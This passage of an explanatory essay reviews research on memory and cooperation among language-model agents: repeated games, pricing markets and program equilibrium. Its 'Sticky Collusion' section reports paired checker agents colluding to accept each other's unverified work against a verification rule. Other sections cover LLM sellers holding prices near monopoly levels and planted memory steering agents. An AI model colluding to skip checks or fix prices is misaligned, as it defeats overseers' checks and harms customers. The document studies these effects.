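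Cooperation without a record cannot be reciprocity, since the prompt contained nothing about the other player's conduct. It also depended heavily on the game. Without a record, no model cooperated more than 15 per cent of the time in the trust game, whether or not it reasoned in writing, perhaps because a lone defector in that game can double its payoff. Llama and Qwen cooperated every time in the trust game when the prompt included one past round.

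### How can more memory hurt?

A longer record can reduce cooperation even between players with a sensible rule, if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose two players cooperate unless their moves differed in any of the last L rounds, and one of them defects by mistake in 2 per cent of the rounds in which both should cooperate. They then go 50 rounds on average until a mistake, followed by L rounds of punishment, so the share of rounds in which they try to cooperate is

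50/(50 + L).

That is 96 per cent for L = 2 and 38 per cent for L = 80. The longer punishment isn't needed for deterrence either. With the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma and a discount factor of 0.99, a player gains 100 points by defecting and loses 197 from a two-round punishment.

Liu and colleagues propose something similar for language models. An occasional defection leads to retaliation, and both stay in the prompt for up to 80 rounds. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its input, so a prompt full of defections makes another one more likely. In the trust game with a two-round record, for instance, Gemma's reasoning was that switching to cooperation might break a run of defections. With an 80-round record, its reasoning was that the other player kept defecting, and it kept defecting too.

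They also counted two lists of words in the models' written reasoning, one about the future or mutual benefit and the other about following the history. At 80 rounds, words about the future or mutual benefit made up 50 per cent of the counted words in the ten stable combinations and 34 per cent in the other 18. But the history-following list includes "pattern" and "consistently", which a model would also use to describe a long run of cooperation. The counts also can't show whether the reasoning caused the choices or whether models write more about mutual benefit when the record shows it.

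### Inventing a better past

Liu and colleagues tested the role of the record more directly by falsifying it. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column gives the cooperation rate when only the latest two rounds were real:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
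|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The falsified prompt was as long as the real one, so length alone cannot explain the low cooperation with 80 real rounds. Every model also cooperated more when the invented rounds were included than when it saw only the two real rounds, so the invented rounds did more than take the place of bad ones. Anyone who can edit an agent's history can therefore make it cooperate more by adding cooperative acts that never happened. The effect weakened as the number of real rounds grew, and with 40 real rounds Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate was back down to 12 per cent.

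However, both players saw falsified records, and each responded to the other's improved behaviour in the real rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a false record would protect a player who kept defecting.

In a variant with the traveler's dilemma, the invented rounds mixed full cooperation with full defection, in proportions based on each model's earlier play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3 per cent of the time after this mixed history and 42 per cent when all the invented rounds were cooperative. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated about 100 per cent of the time in both cases. This is weak evidence that they would keep cooperating after seeing defections, because they had hardly ever defected earlier and their invented histories presumably contained almost no defections.

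### Short memories, silent models and retraining

Liu and colleagues paired two copies of each model, one that saw two rounds of the game and one that saw 80, to separate the effect of what happened from the effect of how much of it an agent sees. In the trust game, the copy with the shorter record cooperated 10 to 28 points more often in all five models. Both copies played the same rounds, so the difference seems to come from the length of their records. However, player 1 had the shorter record in the reported pairs, and the trust game's payoffs depend on a player's role, so role could also explain the difference. Repeating the test with the roles swapped would test that explanation.

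The effect of long-memory agents on group cooperation depended on the model. In three-player public goods games with GPT-OSS-20B, the group's cooperation rate fell from 47 per cent when all players had a short record to 16 per cent when two had a long one. With Llama 4 Scout, it rose from 83 to 90 per cent.

Another test removed the written reasoning. With 80 rounds in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7 per cent of the time in the trust game when it reasoned in writing and 100 per cent when it did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally makes the memory curse worse. But their main comparison uses, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at this history length, cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17, higher in four and the same in seven. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53 per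 cent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

The decline sometimes persisted when models were told to output only a move, without reasoning. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 91 per cent at two rounds to 2 per cent at 80. The instruction may not have stopped it from reasoning, however, because OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer.

At a history length of three rounds, the results without reasoning resemble those with reasoning. Gemma contributed 79 per cent of the time in the public goods game at that length and 0 per cent at every other. A mix-up between the two prompts could explain this, so these three-round results probably deserve little weight.

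Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 80 rounds of history in its context, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50 to 100 per cent. The rate also rose in three games that were not part of the training: from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveler's dilemma. Cooperating has a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so the model had not just learned to repeat the label used in training.

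The retrained model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues selected its training examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. Training a second copy on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning would help to separate the two explanations. A match between two retrained copies also cannot show whether either would still punish a defector. The retrained model probably did not cooperate unconditionally, because between an eighth and a quarter of its runs in the traveler's dilemma still ended in a race to undercut at some history lengths.

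### When a single remembered encounter does harm

In a crowd simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, agents cooperated less when they received a record of their latest encounters with each neighbour. Cooperation fell from about 90 per cent with no record to 26 per cent with one encounter, 14 per cent with two and 8 per cent with three. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5 as large clusters of cooperators gave way to scattered defectors.

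The agents in those runs had randomly assigned scores for personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. When Hishiki and colleagues left the scores out of the prompt, cooperation still fell as memory increased, but only from 96 per cent to 83, then 75, then 51. They suggest that agents whose personalities make them prone to defect create distrust, which a longer memory then spreads through the population.

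Agents in the crowd saw their neighbours' current choices even without a record, so adding one encounter is perhaps closer to going from one round to two in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. This may explain why the result looks like the opposite of the jump from no record to one round in that game.

Having more neighbours also exposed agents to more defections. Half of the agents started out defecting, and the simulation flipped each agent's choice with a probability of 3 per cent at every step. Among 17 neighbours, at least one flip occurs in about 40 per cent of steps, so the records soon contained defections that no model had chosen. Agents could also leave their neighbours. They lost points when both sides defected, but an agent with no neighbours lost nothing.

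A program that rates the tone of sentences from −1 to +1 gave the agents' remarks about the past an average of +0.60 with no record and −0.24 with a record of three encounters. A similar shift, from +0.49 to −0.09, appeared in the first 30 steps. Hishiki and colleagues take this as evidence that the model itself responds more negatively to longer records, although the early records did contain a lot of bad behaviour because so many agents started as defectors.

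An earlier version of the paper also reported experiments with Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. The revised version omits them pending further validation, so there is no reliable comparison between models yet.

### Cutting the record in the middle of a game

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Google play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, the software deleted the program's defections from the record, showed only the last three or seven rounds, or left the record alone. Cooperation fell by 5.1 points when the defections were deleted, 4.4 points when the models saw only the last three rounds, and 7.0 points when they saw the last seven.

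Monoli and colleagues conclude that deleting the evidence of defection makes cooperation collapse further. Their control group doesn't support this, because cooperation also fell by 5.4 points when nobody edited the record. Some agents never received any history, so editing it could not affect them. Their cooperation still fell by 0.7 to 6.0 points across the four conditions, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise.

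Some agents also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the edit. Their cooperation fell by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for agents that did not reflect. Monoli and colleagues infer that an agent's own notes keep it defecting after the evidence is removed. That could well happen, but the gap between agents that reflected and those that did not was about as large in the control group, where the evidence remained.

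Before round 14, agents playing against a program that always defects cooperated 34 per cent of the time without a history and 17 per cent with one. Cooperating with this program only loses points, so the history helped the agents by lowering their cooperation rate.

### People who could see only a few rounds

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with 368 university students. The students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which differ from those in Liu and colleagues' version only in scale. In each round they were paired at random and anonymously, and the screen showed the last zero to four rounds between the two partners. The students had no other way to track a partner, so the screen limited what they could remember about that person.

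Cooperation started near 50 per cent in all groups. It fell to about 10 per cent with no record and eventually rose above 50 per cent with a record of any length. It was highest, at about 60 per cent, with a two-round record, which produced significantly more cooperation than no record or a four-round record.

The students without a record had presumably learned from experience that strangers in their group defect. A language model with an empty record can't learn this during a game, because every round looks like the first to it.

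Between 70 and 80 per cent of the students mainly cooperated with partners who had cooperated in more than half of the visible rounds. Ma and colleagues model such a player's probability of cooperating with another player of the same kind as

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where n is the number of times the partner cooperated in the last L rounds, and α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30 fit the data. The second factor grows with L, because a longer record of good behaviour made people less likely to defect on a cooperative partner. The first factor shrinks with L if the record contains any defections. Going from two visible rounds to four raises the probability from 91 to 99 per cent for a partner with a perfect record, but lowers it from 80 to 76 per cent for one who defected half the time.

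Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people also cooperate less when their memory is excessively long. But the longest memory it tested was four rounds, which is hardly long. The experiment does support the idea that people can cooperate more when they remember a few rounds than when they remember none or slightly more.

### Does this contradict the folk theorem?

The folk theorem describes which outcomes players can sustain but doesn't predict which ones they will reach. Each additional round a player can see adds possible strategies and removes none. A player who sees 80 rounds can ignore all but the latest and play the memory-one version of grim trigger, and Ueda's result implies that this is still a best reply to another player who does the same.

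More memory therefore can't destroy the cooperative equilibrium in these games. But always defecting is also an equilibrium at every history length, and the theorem doesn't predict which of the two a pair of language models will reach. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated almost throughout the prisoner's dilemma with one round in view but not with 80, and the theorem is consistent with both results.

How other models respond is still unknown. Liu and colleagues used fairly small open models, some of them already old in 2026, and none of the experiments described here used a frontier model from late 2026. The newest model tested was a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which Monoli and colleagues tested only against constant defection. Affonso found that cooperation rates can change greatly between versions of a model, so these results may not carry over to newer ones. A useful test would pair a current model with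 a program that defects once and then cooperates for hundreds of rounds, and vary only how much of the record the model sees.

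## What happens to collusion when language-model agents' memory is summarised, cut or wiped?

When two language-model sellers keep prices high, their memory of the market is text that researchers can edit. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each GPT-4 seller a record of up to 100 past rounds, with both firms' prices and the seller's own sales and profits. The prompt also included two short files from the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. Each round, the model explained its reasoning, rewrote both files and set a price. The files could carry information forward for longer than the record did, so in principle a seller could still punish its rival in round 200 for a price cut in round 20.

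The sellers competed for 300 rounds in the market from Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt, 21 times each. One version stressed profit a second time, and its sellers earned close to monopoly profits. The other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, and prices averaged 1.69, lower but still well above the competitive price. GPT-5.2, tested in February 2026 with the profit-focused prompt, set an average price of 1.79.

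The same memory can lead to different prices in different models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reused the prompts, the record and the notes with DeepSeek-V3.1. Runs ended above the competitive price 76 per cent of the time with the profit-focused prompt and 29 per cent of the time with the other prompt, for which the average price was below the competitive level.

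Fish and colleagues tested sellers without any notes only in a market with a single firm. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, in 11 when the software erased the plans after every round, in 12 when it erased the insights, and in 6 when it erased both. The record of past rounds stayed in the prompt throughout. The notes evidently help GPT-4 find a good price, so the same test with two competing sellers would be hard to interpret. If prices fell without the notes, the sellers might have stopped colluding or just become worse at pricing.

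*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents acting as firms divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly. The agents had persistent memory, but this alone does not show that they needed it to divide the markets.

### Planting a sentence in a seller's notes

Fish and colleagues also rewrote the notes of competing sellers. They reset finished runs to just before an early round and replaced a seller's plans with one sentence from the plans sellers had written. One such sentence was advice to avoid drastic price drops because they could start a price war. They emptied the insights file so that it could not contradict the new plan, left the record of past prices unchanged and had the model set its price again.

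Across 3,024 such tests, warnings about price wars raised the price by 0.039 on average, in a market where a monopolist's markup over cost is about 0.92. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both tests emptied the insights file, so the opposite results must come from the planted sentences. The warnings raised the price more for sellers whose prompt mentioned undercutting (by 0.058) than for the others (by 0.020), which were probably already avoiding price wars. These changes are small and cover a single round, and the tests do not show how long a planted sentence would keep prices up.

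The sellers reacted only mildly to actual price cuts. With the profit-focused prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller's own price was about 0.01 lower in the next round, and this effect roughly halved in each later round. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.70 for one round earns 35.5, a gain of 2.8. Reactions of the measured size would cost it only about 1.1 in total, so they would not deter even a seller that valued future profits as much as current ones.

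Fish and colleagues call this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. The sellers may have reacted much more strongly to large price cuts than the average shows, so the threat of punishment may have been real. But they may instead have kept prices high because of warnings in their notes about a price war that would never have come. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners, would help distinguish these explanations.

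### Raw records and summaries

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two designs for a language-model seller. In the first, which closely follows the design above, the seller reads a raw record that includes its rival's prices and sets a new price every round. In the second, the seller reads a summary of its own results and does not see its rival's prices. It assigns a probability to each possible price, and software draws its prices from that distribution for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Sellers in both designs also keep notes.

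The memory designs led to very different prices in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Customers received 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when both sellers read raw records, and 95 per cent when both read summaries.

The summaries may not explain the whole effect, because the designs also differ in output format and update interval. The interval matters in theory because, if a seller revises its prices only every 50 rounds, a rival can undercut it for up to 50 rounds before the seller reacts. At a discount factor of 0.98 per round, a payoff 50 rounds later is worth only 0.36 times as much as the same payoff now. A punishment that needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 would then no longer deter undercutting.

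Bichler and colleagues therefore changed the raw-record design step by step. They used the market from Calvano and colleagues and an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

| Change to the raw-record seller | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| It chooses from a fixed list of prices | Still about 1 |
| It assigns probabilities to those prices | Still about 1 |
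| It reads a shorter raw record | No decrease |
| It no longer sees the rival's prices | Roughly halved |
| It reads a summary instead of the raw record | Roughly halved |
| It reads a summary without the rival's prices | Lower still |
| All of this, with probabilities and updates every 50 rounds | 0.13 |

Changing the information in the prompt had a large effect, while changing only the output format had little. Each row is based on only five runs, and results varied widely between runs when the information changed, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

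Shortening the record did not lower prices, which fits the theory that remembering one or a few past rounds can be enough to sustain a high price. A summary of many more rounds can be less useful for sustaining it. For instance, an average profit over 50 rounds does not show whether the rival undercut the seller in one of them.

The models' written explanations also changed. With raw records and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the explanations discussed the rival, for instance by mentioning price wars. With summaries and hidden rival prices, only 3 to 6 per cent did. Bichler and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

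Sellers that read summaries can still charge high prices if they face a different kind of seller. In one run, a seller with a raw record competed with one that saw only a summary of its own results, and prices averaged 0.26. Competitive prices in this market go up to about 0.13, and the ceiling is 0.36. The seller with the raw record kept returning to high prices, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much.

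In another run with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one seller had a raw record and the other a summary, but each saw the other's prices. Both sellers charged the maximum in almost every round. These are single runs, so they show only that such outcomes are possible. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of the high prices collusion, and they did not test whether a seller could have gained by undercutting.

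### Unequal patience and unequal records

Real competitors will rarely have identical agents with identical information. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much differences between agents and their information matter in pricing games, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a long or short period.

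Two patient sellers charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged about the competitive price. When a patient seller was paired with a short-sighted one, the markup was 10 per cent. It was 7 per cent when one seller had less access to its rival's past prices than the other. The theory predicts this lower markup, since a seller has to detect price cuts to punish them. However, the markup may also be lower because a seller with less information sets worse prices.

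Fish and colleagues found no such effect of patience. When they changed one of their prompts to say that profit now is always preferable to profit later, prices remained at 1.69 and the sellers wrote about price wars more often. A vague preference for early profit probably influences a language model less than an explicit time horizon does. Another possible explanation is that thinking about the future in any form makes price wars seem more important.

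Among Keppo and colleagues' sellers, a difference in model size barely affected prices. A large and a small version of the model charged 21 per cent above the competitive price, with the large one leading and the small one following. When a language model faced a Q-learner, prices were only 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learner's rule was frozen and 8 per cent if it kept learning. Adding a third seller did not make high prices harder to sustain, but adding a fourth and fifth did. The markup was 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

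### Two agents that learn to skip a check

None of these pricing experiments wiped memory after the sellers had settled on high prices. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) wiped agents' memory after a different kind of collusion had formed, in which two agents jointly break a rule about checking each other's work.

The task comes from Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). In each episode, two agents, Alice and Bob, each test a short Python function and record whether it has a bug. They then send each other two messages of at most 200 characters about their work, and each accepts or rejects the other's result. The rule is that each agent must base its verdict on the other's complete log. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit into the messages, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

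The reward encourages the agents to accept each other's work, because accepting usually earns more than rejecting. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on the other's work is correct, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work is correct. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. In some runs the agents openly agreed to accept, and in others one of them privately relaxed the rule.

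Cahyono let pairs of agents play for rewards until both had accepted in the same episode twice, and then saved their entire history. The software could resume each saved history many times and change one factor each time. This isolates the effect of the change, because every version starts from the same past. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models, 45 in all, and 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes:

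| What happened next | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped with an announcement | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stopped, old messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards stopped, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
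| Rewards stopped, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded, but once collusion had formed, it mostly continued without rewards. Announcing that rewards had ended visibly affected only GPT-6-Luna.

Wiping both memories ended collusion in all 45 histories. This result is nearly automatic with stateless models, because a wiped agent is in the same position as a new one, and new agents without rewards reject. The effect may not last if the rewards continue. When they did, all 15 wiped DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five episodes, as were four Gemini pairs and two GPT-6-Luna pairs.

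### What survives a partial deletion?

Deleting only one part of the agents' memory left some collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna without its old messages. In the other eight, the agents colluded in 26 to 100 per cent of episodes.

Different parts of an agent's memory can contain the same information. Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept still accepted in 22 of 23 episodes after Cahyono deleted their old messages, including the agreement itself. Pairs that had started colluding without an agreement accepted in only 11 of 50. The pairs with an agreement had probably repeated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

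Cahyono also took five of the GPT-6-Luna histories and, after rewards stopped without notice, limited the agents' memory to a moving window of the most recent episodes. With a window of two episodes, collusion ended immediately, although the window at first included an episode in which both agents had accepted. With a window of five, they colluded in 24 per cent of the first five episodes and in none of the next five. With the full history, the rate was 72 per cent in both periods.

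A two-episode window would be enough for a strategy such as win-stay-lose-shift, which needs only one past round. But these agents seem to have needed evidence in memory that accepting had earned rewards. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of the window, even though the agents could still see recent episodes in which they had colluded without a reward.

### Replacing one of the agents

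Wiping only one agent's memory amounts to replacing it with a new agent. After rewards had stopped, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, so the pair no longer colluded. The agent that kept its memory still accepted the newcomer's unverified work 73 per cent of the time with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

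If rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Half of the GPT-6-Luna pairs and 13 of the 15 Gemini pairs colluded again within five episodes, far more than when Cahyono wiped both memories. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was a different model.

Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learners lost their high profits when they met new partners, because their rules were suited to the rivals they had trained with. An agent that has come to accept summaries as evidence, by contrast, can accept them from any partner.

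### Habit or punishment?

A threat of punishment can hardly explain the agents' persistence, though that persistence looks like loyalty to a collusive agreement. When both agents have done their own task correctly, they get 20 points each if both accept, 10 each if only one accepts, and nothing if neither does. An agent that rejects therefore lowers its own reward as well as its partner's. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment has to outweigh the gain from defecting, but here an agent gains nothing by defecting.

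When the rewards stopped, the agents also lost their means of monitoring each other. Until then, they had learned from a review after each episode whether the other's verdict was correct. Without it, an agent could learn of a rejection only if the other mentioned it in a later message. Collusion continued anyway, so it seems unlikely that the agents accepted because they feared the consequences of rejecting.

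Cahyono also tried penalties while the rewards continued. An agent lost 10 points for each unverified acceptance, but collusion did not drop significantly, with rates of 66, 100 and 98 per cent. The penalty was too small to make collusion unprofitable, because two agents that correctly accepted each other's work still earned 10 points each, compared with nothing if both rejected. Adding a message that named the violation lowered the rate to 19 per cent for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 per cent for DeepSeek and 86 per cent for Gemini.

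A pilot with GPT-6-Luna tested whether colluding agents would protect each other. After the verdicts, an auditor asked each agent whether the other had sent its complete log, and the other agent lost 10 points if the honest answer was "no" and the agent gave it. The agents had accepted unverified work in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet they answered the auditor honestly all 60 times. When one agent admitted that its work might be wrong and asked the other to accept it as a favour, the other accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

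These results fit habit better than a pact. Cahyono tried to rule out repetition by using histories that ended before the agents had started to collude, and so consisted mostly of rejections. When a new rule allowed the agents to rely on summaries, 88 of their first 90 verdicts were acceptances, so they evidently don't keep repeating old verdicts when a new rule tells them otherwise. But the rule stayed the same in the main experiment, so this control does not exclude a habit that lasts until the instructions change. The moving-window pilot is better evidence against repetition, but it covers only five histories.

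The behaviour is harder to judge because the rule was impossible to follow, and a conscientious human reviewer might also start relying on summaries if no complete log ever arrived. When Cahyono removed the character limit and planted faults in Bob's work, agents that had previously colluded accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they apparently had no general tendency to approve bad work.

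All the main results come from this one artificial task and a single author, who has published the code and the records of the runs. A small trial on database searches, again with GPT-6-Luna, confirmed that collusion can survive an unannounced end to the rewards. But when the end was announced, the agents then colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes. The main experiment included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer may give up collusion more easily. The agents also kept their full transcripts, so the experiment does not show whether collusion would survive if they had only a summary.

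### Wiped sellers that read the public record

Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in two markets with GPT-6-Luna. In the first, pairs of sellers used the prompts and notes from Fish and colleagues. Three of five pairs settled on collusive prices within 30 rounds, and the other two charged more than a monopolist would. When the three colluding pairs kept their memory, their prices stayed in the collusive range for all of the next ten rounds. With one seller in each pair replaced, prices were in that range in 9 of 30 rounds, and with both replaced, in 1 of 30.

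The replacement sellers started close to the highest price that the prompt allowed, above the monopoly price. Collusion ended because these prices were too high to count as collusive, not because the sellers competed. The result is therefore not strong evidence that collusion depends on memory.

The second market was an auction with five buyers and five sellers, in which the sellers could chat with each other and were under pressure to raise their margins. After 20 trading hours, Cahyono removed the pressure in some versions, and in one of these also wiped the sellers' memory and chat. Nothing changed in any version for the next ten hours. The sellers whose memory was wiped read the public record of past trades and asked the same price as before.

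Cahyono considers both pilots unusable because new sellers had no tendency to charge competitive prices. Without that tendency, sellers that keep the old price after their memory is wiped may be colluding again or just copying a number. In the auction, each seller had only one item to sell per hour and could not gain by undercutting the others, so nothing pushed prices back towards the competitive level of $90. Prices started clearly above that level in only one of the five sessions, at about $97.

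The auction still shows that a price can survive a wipe of sellers' private memory if it remains in a public record, much as a pricing program can use posted prices as memory. It is unknown whether the sellers whose memory was wiped would also have punished someone who undercut that price, since nobody had a reason to undercut it.

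## Can agents cooperate conditionally without remembering anything?

An agent with no record of past play can still cooperate conditionally if it can read its counterpart's program, simulate what the counterpart would do, or rely on an outsider to enforce a deal. Two agents that run on the same model may also cooperate because they choose alike, but then neither is responding to the other.

### Reading the other side's code

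Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the others' source code before it acts. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If B submits the same program as A, both cooperate and, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each earns 3. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

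The players don't need to be patient either, because the punishment comes in the same round as the defection and the defector never gains from defecting.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. In equilibrium, programs can produce any payoffs that players could reach by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. As in repeated games, this includes unfair outcomes, such as one where B's program always cooperates and A's defects half the time at random.

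This scheme works only if both players write exactly the same text. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that it breaks if one player adds an extra space or writes the same rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Two companies that wrote their programs separately would probably both end up defecting, even if both wanted to cooperate.

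A program can instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a program that searches for such a proof up to a fixed length, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This seems circular, since each must prove that the other cooperates, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the proof exists. The approach is less promising for language models, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

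Language models can at least write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submitted Python strategies that received the opponent's code as input, and some analysed that code and adapted to it.

Transparency replaces memory here, and the code each agent shows has to be the code that actually runs. If B can swap a cooperative program for one that looks the same to A but defects, A's program can't respond to the swap, so B gains by making it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, and neither randomises over programs, the only outcomes left are the equilibria of the ordinary one-shot game. Testing the other program on sample inputs doesn't solve the problem if that program can distinguish a test from the real interaction.

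Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. In their simulations, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation, and cooperative programs also spread more easily.

### Copying what the other program would do

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour rather than its exact code. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

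If both players submit this program, A's program simulates B's, which may simulate A's, and so on. The chain stops when one of the simulated programs takes the ε option and cooperates. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each program further up the chain, until the real players cooperate. At ε = 0.05, each player's program runs 19 simulations on average.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, and the two have the same threshold for deterring defection. Suppose B's program defects with a small probability x. B gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, but it loses 3 when A defects against it, which A's program now does with probability (1 − ε)x. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

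2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε ≤ 1/3.

Tit-for-tat needs δ ≥ 2/3, so 1 − ε plays the part of the discount factor.

The program can also cooperate with partners that someone else designed differently. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the program can form a cooperative equilibrium with one that searches for proofs.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would usually simulate two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. These programs can achieve essentially the full range of folk-theorem payoffs, but no simulation-based program can achieve all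 of them without shared random numbers.

### A history made of simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that simulates both players together and shows them the result before they choose. If there were only one simulation, players who had just watched it would know that they were in the real game, where nobody would respond to their choice, so they would defect.

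The device therefore gives the simulated players access to the same device. Each time somebody uses it, it runs another simulation with probability p and otherwise returns nothing. When it returns nothing, the players at that level act without seeing any results. The players one level up see what they did, the players above them see the choices from both levels, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' choices affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether it is real.

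Suppose the real players see three simulated rounds of mutual cooperation. Under grim trigger, they cooperate, but they would defect if any of those rounds contained a defection. A player considering defection has to take into account that it may be in one of the simulations, where defecting would gain it nothing and make the real players defect.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, meaning that the same strategies earn the same expected payoffs in both. The real players act after exactly t simulated rounds with probability

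pᵗ(1 − p).

In a repeated game, the round that comes after t earlier ones has a weight of δᵗ(1 − δ) in a player's total payoff, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The two expressions are equal when p = δ. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of the repeated game, and the real choice to a last round that nobody can recognise as the last.

Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation when p ≥ 1/2. The average number of simulations is only one at p = 1/2, but 99 at p = 0.99. If the players know the maximum number of simulations, cooperation unravels as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

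The agents in this game still respond to a history, but it records what they would do rather than what they did. In place of memory, they need computing power, a trusted party to run the device, and simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. Such simulations are easy to create for simple tasks. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, two donors each submit a program that decides how much to give based on what the other gives, and a third party runs the simulations and makes the donations. If the agents had to pay from their own online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

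The folk theorem that follows from the equivalence also allows bad and unfair outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if every player gains from it. That condition doesn't protect the customers of two sellers who use the device to keep prices high, because the customers are not players.

### Contracts and mediators

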